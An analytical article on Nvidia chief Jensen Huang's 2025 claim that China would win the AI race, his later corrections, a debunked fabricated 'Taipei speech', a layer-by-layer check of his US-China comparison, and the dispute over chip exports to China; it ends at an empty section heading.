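# Jensen Huang's claim that China will win the AI race

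## The remark of 5 November 2025 and the correction that followed

On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." According to the newspaper, his reasons were cheaper energy and looser regulation in China. Within hours Nvidia published a statement in which Huang said China was slightly behind the United States and urged America to win. Two days later, in Taiwan, he told reporters that he had only meant to point out how good China was at AI.

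The remark drew attention because Huang led Nvidia, which a week earlier had become the first company worth $5 trillion. He founded the company and led it for three decades, until he resigned in November 2026, as Croucher reported in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026). Huang also wanted Washington to let him sell more advanced chips in China, and had just failed to get permission. His forecast of a Chinese victory could therefore be a sincere warning or lobbying, and what he said during 2025 contains some of both.

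### Nvidia, CUDA and the export controls

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. A GPU does many simple calculations at once. Video games need this, as does training neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave an example on a panel at the Financial Times' AI conference in London (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). In 2010, a colleague told him how Google was using a neural network on 16,000 ordinary processors to find cats on the internet. Dally and another researcher repeated the experiment on 48 GPUs.

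CUDA is the software platform that programs must use to run on Nvidia's chips. Programmers have built AI tools on it since the late 2000s, and a laboratory that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite or retune working code. Developers who start on CUDA therefore tend to stay, so Huang cares a good deal about where they learn to program. He argues that letting Nvidia sell its chips in China would serve the US national interest because China would come to depend on the United States, as Quartz reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'*.

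US export controls restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales to China of chips above certain levels of computing power and data-transfer speed. The rule covered Nvidia's best AI chips, so Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just under the limits. A year later the department changed the limits to cover those too, and Nvidia developed the H20, a weaker chip for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well.

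That decision lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China. In August Huang met President Donald Trump at the White House and agreed to give the federal government a share of the revenue, which Business Report (2025) called highly unusual in the international technology trade. The share was 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang confirms there are no plans to ship Blackwell GPUs* (2025).

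By then Beijing was steering Chinese companies away from American chips. Regulators advised them not to buy the H20, and the government said it planned a national security review of Nvidia's chips. Wu explained in *Nvidia CEO says no plans to ship 'anything' to China in standoff*, a Bloomberg report, that the Communist Party wanted to support Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese companies developing their own AI chips, partly so that China would not depend on American technology. In the week of Huang's remark, Reuters reported that Beijing had barred American chips from AI data centres with government funding. DW's *媒體:中國下令數據中心須採用國產AI晶片* (2025) covered the order in Chinese on 6 November. Nvidia therefore faced Chinese resistance to the weaker chips that Washington would let it sell, while an American ban still covered its best ones.

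### Huang's earlier estimates of the gap

Huang had talked about China's position all year, and his estimate varied. In April 2025 he told reporters at a technology conference in Washington that China was "not behind", but also that it might be "right behind", according to Cove in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*. He also called the contest "a long-term, infinite race". His November forecast that China would win is strange given that description, because an infinite race, taken literally, has no winner.

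Huang had used the word "nanoseconds" in September, on the investment podcast BG2. Tom's Hardware reported the line as a claim about chipmaking, while PC Gamer took it to cover both AI technology and chipmaking, and it is unclear what he thought the nanoseconds measured. In the same interview he described the Chinese competitor as "formidable, innovative, hungry, fast-moving, underregulated", so he had already complained about regulation several weeks before he spoke to the Financial Times.

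He also repeatedly cited the number of Chinese researchers, though his claim varied. In August he said that about half of the world's AI researchers "are in China", according to Axios's *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. On another occasion, quoted in Combs's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, he told reporters that half of them "are Chinese" and pointed to the many Chinese people in American laboratories. The difference matters because a Chinese researcher in California adds to American strength, and Huang used the second version to argue for easier immigration.

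In October, Huang said at an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities that Nvidia was "100% out" of China and had gone from "95% market share to 0%". Nvidia's forecasts now assumed no Chinese sales, and any would be "a bonus", Quartz reported in *Nvidia isn't going back to China anytime soon, CEO signals*. He had earlier valued the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion and expected the market to grow by half each year. Ma (2025) reported that Huang also warned at the Citadel event that policies that harm China can often harm the United States too, and sometimes more.

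Huang sounded confident at Nvidia's conference in Washington in the last week of October. "It is absolutely the case that we can lose this race," he said. "But we are well ahead today." He asked for policies to raise energy production and attract developers, so that the United States could win 80% of the global AI market.

"China is going to win" came about a week after "well ahead today". No new Chinese model or chip from those days explains the change, but several events affected Nvidia's hopes of selling Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, in China. Trump had said that he would raise Blackwell with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, but after they met in South Korea on 30 October, he said the subject had not come up. Huang, who was in the country for a business summit, told reporters the next day that he still hoped to sell Blackwell in China, saying "I hope so someday" (Fortune, 2025).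 Trump then told CBS that the most advanced chips would not go to China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hinted that China might have Blackwell once it was a year or two out of date, as Tom's Hardware noted. On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that selling Blackwell to China was "not something we're interested in". Trump did not approve sales of the H200, from the generation before Blackwell, until December.

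Huang spoke to the Financial Times the next day. The timing does not establish his motive, since he could have believed what he said even after losing a lobbying fight. But it makes the remark hard to treat as a fresh technical assessment.

### What the Financial Times printed

Huang was in London that Wednesday to receive the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which he shared with six other AI pioneers. He talked to the newspaper on the sidelines of its Future of AI Summit. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025) reproduced a passage of the article, and in it the newspaper put these words of Huang's in quotation marks:

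- "China is going to win the AI race."
- "cynicism", for what holds back the West, including the United States and Britain
- "We need more optimism."
- "50 new regulations", for the possible result of new rules on AI in American states
- "Power is free."

The rest is the reporter's summary, including the explanation that most later accounts repeated, that China will win because of lower energy costs and looser regulation. The summary also contrasts American state rules with the Chinese energy subsidies that make it cheaper for local companies to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Huang clearly complained about regulation and talked about power, but readers have to rely on the newspaper for whether he gave either as a reason for his forecast. The passage also doesn't include the question he was answering or any condition he may have attached. A condition such as "if we carry on like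 this" would make his remark a warning rather than a prediction.

The fragments do not hold up well as literal claims. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China 'Will Win' the Global AI Race* objected that the United States had no federal AI regulation and that Trump's AI plan aimed at deregulation, so the "50 new regulations" were a fear about what the states might do. The Financial Times had itself reported that subsidies cut the energy bills of some Chinese data centres by up to half, which is a large discount but does not make power free.

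Other outlets expanded or tidied the quotations. Macao News printed a full sentence in quotation marks, in which Huang says that 50 new regulations will emerge if all 50 states adopt their own rules. The Financial Times passage quotes only the words "50 new regulations". The longer sentence may well capture what he meant, but it looks like a paraphrase printed as a quotation.

No recording or transcript of the interview appears to be public. There is a public record of a panel at the same summit, where Huang sat with Dally and four other prizewinners, and the two events are easy to confuse. Windows Central's *China is going to win the AI race* (2025), for example, describes what Huang said "at the AI summit". The Singju Post dates the panel to 6 November, while Liang and Hsiao's *Jensen Huang and AI pioneers debate whether field is in a bubble* (2025) gives the date as 5 November, the day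 of the prize. Huang made no forecast about China on the panel. When the moderator asked whether AI was a financial bubble, he answered that almost every GPU in the world was in use and that most people had yet to start using AI.

The only source for the remark is the Financial Times's account of a conversation, but there is little reason to doubt it. The newspaper named the speaker and the occasion, and Nvidia replied the same day without disputing the words.

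### The statement on X

Late on Wednesday, Nvidia posted a two-sentence reply on X in Huang's name.

With "As I have long said", Huang presents the statement as a restatement of old views. That is fair for the "nanoseconds" line, which he had used in September and, according to Quartz, many times. But he had said nothing in public that year that went as far as the forecast that China would win. The phrase also let him correct the interview without mentioning it.

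He continued, "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI." This replaces a claim about the future with one about the present, and the two are compatible because a country that is slightly behind can still be likely to win. The new wording is also gloomier than what he had told his own conference a week earlier, since "well ahead today" implies a comfortable lead and "nanoseconds" implies almost none.

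With his next words, "It's vital that America wins", Huang effectively withdrew the forecast that China "is going to" win. He never wrote that the forecast was wrong, but he would hardly call an American victory vital if he thought a Chinese one was settled.

Huang ended the statement by saying that America should win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". He still warned that the race was close, but no longer said with certainty who would win. He also dropped the interview's complaints about cynicism, state regulation and the price of power, and returned to Nvidia's oldest argument about China, the case against export controls. "Worldwide" includes China, where Huang says half of AI researchers are, and an American company can win them only if Washington lets it sell to them.

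The House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party responded with a post that used Huang's word "nanoseconds" against Nvidia and accused the company of having helped a blacklisted Chinese firm.

### The explanation in Taiwan

Huang landed in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, on the afternoon of Friday 7 November to visit TSMC and attend its sports day. Reporters asked him about the interview. According to Wu, he explained that he had only meant to point out China's prowess in AI. According to a Yahoo Taiwan summary quoted by the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts, he said he had not meant that Western countries were behind China, as people had understood him to say. He said the world was fiercely competitive and the United States had to run faster. TVBS News reported in *Jensen Huang in Tainan for TSMC plant tour, sports day* (2025) that he praised China's progress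 and again mentioned its share of AI researchers.

On Friday Huang retreated further. On Wednesday night he had replaced the forecast with a different estimate, but now he said, in effect, that he had made no forecast. That is difficult to reconcile with the sentence the Financial Times printed, in which he named a winner and did not mention prowess. Judging by everything else he said that year, he most likely believed that China was close and that American policy was making things worse, and overstated that view with a blunt phrase. In December, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, he compared the two countries more carefully, layer by layer, from energy up to applications.

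He also told the reporters in Tainan that Nvidia had "no active discussions" about Blackwell sales to China and was "not planning to ship anything" there. "It's up to China when they would like Nvidia products to go back," he said, adding that he hoped China would change its policy. Two days earlier he had focused on American cynicism rather than the Chinese boycott. Both problems were real, and he tended to stress whichever one his listeners could do something about.

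### The alleged Taipei speech

A much longer and angrier version of the remark has circulated in Chinese since that week. According to the text that a reader submitted to Cofacts, Huang spoke on the evening of 5 November in a private room of the Grand Hyatt in Taipei to twelve guests, including executives of TSMC and Foxconn and partners of two American venture capital firms. "China is going to win. Period," he supposedly told them. In this version, he said that China had a million people working on AI around the clock, against perhaps 20,000 in Silicon Valley, and that Huawei was making 200,000 advanced chips a month. He supposedly also called the export controls "the dumbest thing we've ever done" and said that by 2027 China would have more compute than the rest of the world combined. According to the same text, three guests then leaked the speech to the Financial Times, and Bloomberg and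 Reuters confirmed it line by line.

Huang cannot have given this speech at that time and place. On 4 November he was in Berlin, where a Reuters photographer took his picture at a press conference. TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* (2025) used the photograph. On 5 November he was in London. Princeton University's *Nobel laureate John Hopfield and alumna Fei-Fei Li honored by King Charles* (2025) dates the prize ceremony at St James's Palace to that day and mentions that the prizewinners visited Downing Street beforehand. The BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers* shows him there with the King and quotes what he said after the ceremony. A dinner that ended at midnight in Taipei ended at four in the afternoon in London, and the flight takes about thirteen hours. To catch even the end of the dinner, he would have had to leave London by three that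 morning, before the ceremony.

Lee reported for Reuters, from a live television broadcast, that Huang arrived in Tainan, Taiwan, on 7 November for his fourth public visit of the year. TVBS News reported that he was scheduled to spend five hours there before going to Taipei, at the end of three weeks abroad.

The story of the leak is not credible either. The Financial Times attributed the remark to a conversation with its own reporter at its own conference. The submitted text claims that Nvidia would say only "No comment", but the company had published Huang's statement on the night of the interview. A second version, Cofacts' *NVIDIA 黃仁勳閉門談話疑洩漏* (2025), quotes that statement but still includes the dinner. The submitted text also states that the room had no phones and no recorder, yet it provides a complete word-for-word transcript in two languages. A Cofacts volunteer called Lin made the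 same objection but marked the message only as containing personal opinion, which is much too mild a label.

The speech probably convinces people because parts of it resemble things Huang does say. He has often warned that export controls will push China to build strong competitors, and the opening line is close to the real quotation. Early in 2025, a moving open letter, supposedly from Huang to his staff about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had already spread through Taiwanese messaging apps. The Taiwan FactCheck Center established, with Nvidia's confirmation, that the letter was fabricated. No comparable ruling on the Taipei speech seems to exist, and the speech's author is unknown, but the dates alone are reason enough not to attribute its figures or insults to Huang.

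On 23 November 2026, shortly after his resignation, a user of the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reposted the speech as an internal talk, under the title *AI中国赢……黄仁勋内部讲话狂传*, and wrote that it was spreading widely again.

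## Huang's December 2025 comparison of the two countries, checked layer by layer

On 3 December 2025, four weeks after the London interview, Huang appeared at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its president, John Hamre, asked him whether the United States was really losing to China. "It was a very good headline," Huang replied, but he complained that it lacked "the disclaimer part, the foundation part". He did not supply the disclaimer in the transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). Instead, he offered to "handicap" the race, and he divided AI into five layers, each resting on the one below.

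| Layer | Who leads, according to Huang | His evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | It has twice as much, and its supply is growing while America's is flat |
| Chips | United States, by "generations" | None, but he warned that China's chip industry doubles every year |
| Infrastructure | China | An American AI data centre takes about three years; China "can build a hospital in a weekend" |
| Models | United States by about six months at the frontier; China "way ahead" on open source | Most of the world's 1.4 million models are open source |
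| Applications | China may pull ahead | 80% of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm, and Americans the reverse |

Huang gave no overall verdict, and adding up the layers would not produce one. A data centre needs electricity, chips and a building at the same time, so whichever is scarcest sets the limit. In 2026 the main shortage was power for American companies and chips for Chinese ones.

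### Energy

Huang was right about the quantity. The United States generated 4,430 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026). China used 10,400, according to official data reported in Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). That is about 2.3 times as much, ignoring the small difference between generation and use. American generation stagnated from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, but it grew by 2.8% in 2025, or about 120 terawatt-hours. China's consumption grew by 5%, or roughly 500 terawatt-hours.

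He was wrong about the price of power. He told Hamre that American power cost more to begin with, that China then took 50% off, and that Americans therefore paid "four to eight times the cost". That would require the American price to be two to four times the Chinese one before the discount. ACER (2026), the European Union's agency for energy regulators, put industrial electricity in 2024 at 75 euros per megawatt-hour in the United States and 67 in China. In IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, European prices for heavy industry in 2025 were about double the American ones but only about 50% above the Chinese, which implies that American heavy industry paid less than Chinese.

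Newer figures are also close. American industrial customers paid 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, and commercial customers, which include data centres, paid 14.47 cents, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). *Track Electricity Prices* (2026), from the data vendor Intratec, put China's industrial price at 0.617 yuan in April, or about 8.6 cents.

Few data centres qualify for the Chinese power discount. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer it to large data centres that run Chinese chips, but not to those that run Nvidia's, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* gives the discounted price as about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The American industrial price is 1.7 times that, and the commercial price is 2.6 times. The gap reaches Huang's range only when subsidised power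 in Inner Mongolia is compared with California's average price of 29 cents.

A chip's power use and price help show how much even the full discount would be worth. Nvidia sells its B300 chip, part of the Blackwell generation, in racks of 72. Huang told Hamre that such a system draws 200,000 watts and costs $3 million, and TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* gives the same price. That is about 2.8 kilowatts and $41,700 per chip. Running all year, a chip uses about 24,300 kilowatt-hours. If the owner writes off the purchase over five years, the chip costs about $8,300 a year before electricity.

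| Electricity price | Cents per kWh | Yearly bill per chip | Compared with yearly capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial | 14.47 | $3,520 | 42% |
| US industrial | 9.64 | $2,350 | 28% |
| Chinese industrial | 8.6 | $2,100 | 25% |
| Chinese, subsidised | 5.6 | $1,360 | 16% |

These sums leave out cooling and the building. Paying the subsidised Chinese price for power instead of the American industrial price would save about $1,000 a year, or 9% of the combined cost of chip and power. But a B300 doesn't qualify for the subsidy, and at the ordinary Chinese price the saving falls to about $250.

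Huawei's chips do qualify for the discount, but they need more electricity for the same work. Provinces offered the discount because Chinese technology companies faced higher power bills after Beijing banned some of Nvidia's more efficient chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for Huang's rack. By this rough estimate, a Huawei customer uses nearly twice as much electricity for the same computing, so the full discount, which halves the price, roughly offsets the extra use.

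The availability of electricity matters much more than its price. A B300 that sits idle for three months without a power connection wastes about $2,100 of its capital cost, almost as much as a year's electricity at the American industrial price. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in, as TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, October 2026) described the same problem at Amazon, but TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reported the deliveries to unready sites only as an allegation.

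In *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for China's state news agency, Liu (2026) writes that Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to need 97 gigawatts of power by 2028 and to fall 70 gigawatts short. It expects a shortfall of 33 gigawatts if the data centres' owners install gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants on site. Some companies are turning old aircraft engines into generators. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad told Liu that these companies want power quickly and do not care about cost or efficiency.

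China can connect new power supply faster. *Powering China's data centres* (Flowers and Thompson, July 2025) puts the wait for a transformer at 48 weeks in China and 143 in the United States, and the development time for an onshore wind farm at two years in China and five in the United States. But plentiful power doesn't guarantee useful computing. According to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, Chinese local governments competed to build data centres and built too many, and many of them stand idle.

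### Chips

Huang's "generations ahead" claim is accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing performance of the H100, which is two generations old. Nvidia's B300 is rated nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance gives Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's compute output, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so China's total is somewhat higher.

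The gap has two main causes. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

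Huang's warning that China will catch up soon rests on a comparison of growth rates. He said that China's chip industry had "doubled, doubled, doubled" while the industry elsewhere grew by 20–30% a year. That is roughly right for the number of AI chips made. Epoch puts Huawei's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, and Nvidia's at 4.5 million and 5.9 million, a rise of 31%. If Huawei doubled its output every year after 2026 and Nvidia kept growing at 31%, it would take Huawei a little over three years to match Nvidia.

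But Nvidia's chips are also improving. The compute of all AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so a company that only doubles its compute each year falls further behind. Huang knew this, because he told the same audience that Nvidia improves performance fivefold or tenfold each year.

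Some critics of Huang's warning make China's large deficit in AI chips look even larger than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Nobody expects an increase that large, but by Epoch's numbers it would take Huawei past Nvidia.

Huawei does better with systems than with single chips. It links 384 chips into one machine, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and Epoch AI thinks the two companies may offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for running a finished model. Software is a weakness. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, describes the Chinese alternatives to CUDA as buggy and badly documented, and Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.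 Huang also predicted that China would export its own complete set of AI technology as soon as it had one. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed worldwide sales of its AI chips in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home.

### Infrastructure

American builders can beat Huang's three-year estimate. Nvidia itself announced in 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. But xAI moved into an empty factory, while Huang was counting from groundbreaking. Many projects run late, which Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, blames on shortages of equipment and labour and on slow permits. The hospital Huang had in mind was probably Wuhan's emergency hospital of early 2020, which took about ten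 days to build, but prefabricated wards are much simpler than an AI data centre.

China builds quickly, but it does not have the largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied the site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated the computers' power use from how much heat the units could remove. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the mix of chips, arriving at about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together make up the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

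That is about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing single sites can mislead, because Huawei spreads its chips across many sites. By August 2026, the Horinger campus had received only about 11% of the 910Cs sold. Still, the campus has an entire zone of nearly identical buildings with too little cooling for powerful AI chips. China seems able to put up buildings sooner than it can fill them with chips, while Amazon gets chips sooner than it can build space for them.

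### Models and applications

"Six months ahead" was a reasonable estimate, and by late 2026 the American lead was probably somewhat longer. In July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, the technology commentator Michael Parekh headlined a post on Chinese AI "Closer Than They Appear". By 29 November, in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Parekh described the American lead as growing to nine months, from an earlier range of three to six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave nine months as an upper limit. Both blamed American restrictions, including a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

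The lead is shorter in cybersecurity. The Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote in a joint report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that Chinese models no longer stay "safely six months behind." Their main example is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the example does little to undermine Huang's estimate. The greater change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

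Huang was right that China leads in open-weight models. The chairmen found that American companies choose Chinese ones because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese models for customer service, programming and inventory. The chairmen oppose this use, as they show in the title of their press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Their finding is more believable because they would have preferred to find a strong American rival.

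There is no good measure of how many companies use Chinese models, and the chairmen admit that much of the use is hard to track. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* repeats an estimate that about 80% of American AI start-ups use them. The number probably comes from Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who later explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups that use open models, and that only 20–30% of start-ups do. By his figures, about a fifth of all the start-ups use Chinese models.

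The Chinese lead also depends on companies continuing to give their models away. The chairmen note that the developers are losing a lot of money with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

On applications, Huang cited history and a poll. He said Britain invented electricity, but the United States applied it faster and more widely and benefited more. Chinese policy follows that logic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for a system that matches humans at everything (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the same preference for models that suit particular industries and make factories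 more productive.

Huang's poll figure is right for China but too low for the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, reprinted in Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Huang said the United States was the "other way around", which would put Americans at about 20%. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The poll also measures attitudes, and people can distrust a technology and still use it every day.

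### Regulation

Huang's comparison has no separate layer for regulation, although he had complained to the Financial Times about American state rules. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York adopted a similar one that December. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, but postponed it before it took effect.

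Politicians in Washington began trying to override such laws before Huang's remark. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, about a week after the CSIS event, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Huang's fear of 50 different rulebooks was reasonable, but the states had mostly asked developers for documents and reports.

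Huang had the comparison backwards for AI models, because China requires more of their developers than the United States does. Since 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot or another generative service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The same rules require the service's output to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material, both visibly and in the file's metadata. None of the three American state laws requires a developer to get a government censor's approval before launch.

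He has a better case on construction. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw in satellite images that data centres had replaced villages. In the United States, residents can vote against them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Officials can also block projects. In New Mexico, regulators held up the gas pipeline for a large data centre, and in September Oracle warned the developer that it would delay its payments if the site missed its 2028 opening, according to Liu. Hamre had suggested at CSIS that the federal government might have to overrule local objectors, but said this was his own comment, not Huang's.

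## The dispute over chip exports, December 2025 to December 2026

On 8 December 2025, five days after the CSIS event, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the government would take a 25% fee. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) describes weeks of discussion with his advisers beforehand. The regulations changed only on 15 January 2026, when the Commerce Department published a new rule in the Federal Register (2026). Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence for so powerful a chip. Now they would consider each application, as long as the exporter certified that:

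- the sale would not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers needed
- China would get at most one chip for every two of the same model shipped to customers in the United States
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment.

The change applied only to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal.

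Democratic senators led by Elizabeth Warren objected within days. *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision* (2025), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, shows them citing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's own statement at his confirmation hearing that he wanted China to "stop using our tools to compete with us". Beijing's campaign against American chips was a bigger obstacle to sales, and it was unclear whether Chinese companies would buy the H200, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

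A month before Trump's announcement, Huang had forecast that China would win the AI race, but there is no evidence that the forecast influenced the announcement. Hamre brought the remark up at CSIS. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did not mention it when he questioned Huang about China for 37 minutes in April 2026. Nor does it appear in the January rule or in Huang's written statement to the Senate that December. Huang's argument about Chinese energy stayed in the debate longer, and Patel used it against him.

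### Huang's case for selling

Huang argues that China will build advanced AI with or without Nvidia, and that a ban only gives Huawei a market without American competition. He says developers who stay on CUDA keep the rest of the world on American technology, and concludes that licensed sales help the United States.

Chip sales to China would certainly help Nvidia. In 2025 Huang told investors that American companies were in effect shut out of a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). By the spring of 2026 Nvidia was making about $60 billion a quarter, according to Patel's figure in ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*. Winning half of the Chinese market would therefore add roughly a tenth to Nvidia's sales, before the government takes its 25% share.

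As evidence that China can manage alone, Huang told Patel that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and that Huawei had just had a record year. But most mainstream chips are no use for training AI, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's AI compute output for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) repeats an estimate that Huawei can meet only 1–4% of Chinese demand. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, so he is arguing against his own financial interest. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese factories could not make even this many chips without foreign tools, which Washington could do more to block. China will therefore still build AI without Nvidia, but less than it would with Nvidia's chips.

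The protected-market argument is stronger over ten years than over two. Huang points out that Nvidia has lost a very large share of the Chinese market and that several Chinese chip companies have since gone public. They can spend the money they raised on better chips. In the short run, though, Huawei gains little from extra customers, because it cannot supply the ones it has. Beijing also protects Huawei regardless of US policy. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to guarantee demand for Huawei's chips and to push Nvidia out once Huawei can replace it.

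Huang's fear for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is that Chinese open-weight models, which developers use worldwide, will one day run best on Chinese chips. He told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first. Patel replied that the AI company Anthropic already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. He added that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, but Chinese rivals came to dominate anyway. Huang answered, "We are not a car," arguing that programmers who have built on one kind of chip rarely want to switch.

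He is right that switching to different chips takes a lot of work. But Anthropic did it for commercial reasons, and a Chinese laboratory under pressure from Beijing has a stronger motive. H200 sales would more likely delay the switch to Huawei than prevent it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects Huang's conclusion regardless of whether the premises are right. He opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In Patel's retelling, Amodei compares the sales to Boeing boasting that it made the casings for nuclear missiles sold to North Korea. The comparison suggests that if a rival gets a dangerous capability, it matters little that an American company supplied the hardware.

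Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said that the same logic would rule out selling memory chips or electricity. The analogy goes too far, since most AI chips are used for ordinary commercial work and nuclear missiles have no such use. But Amodei's argument can still hold without it if extra compute gives China even a modest amount of dangerous capability that it would otherwise lack. Patel tried to get Huang to say whether extra compute would do that.

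Amodei has an interest too, because Chinese laboratories compete with his. Huang told Patel that American policy was giving up the chip market "all for the benefit of one company".

### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

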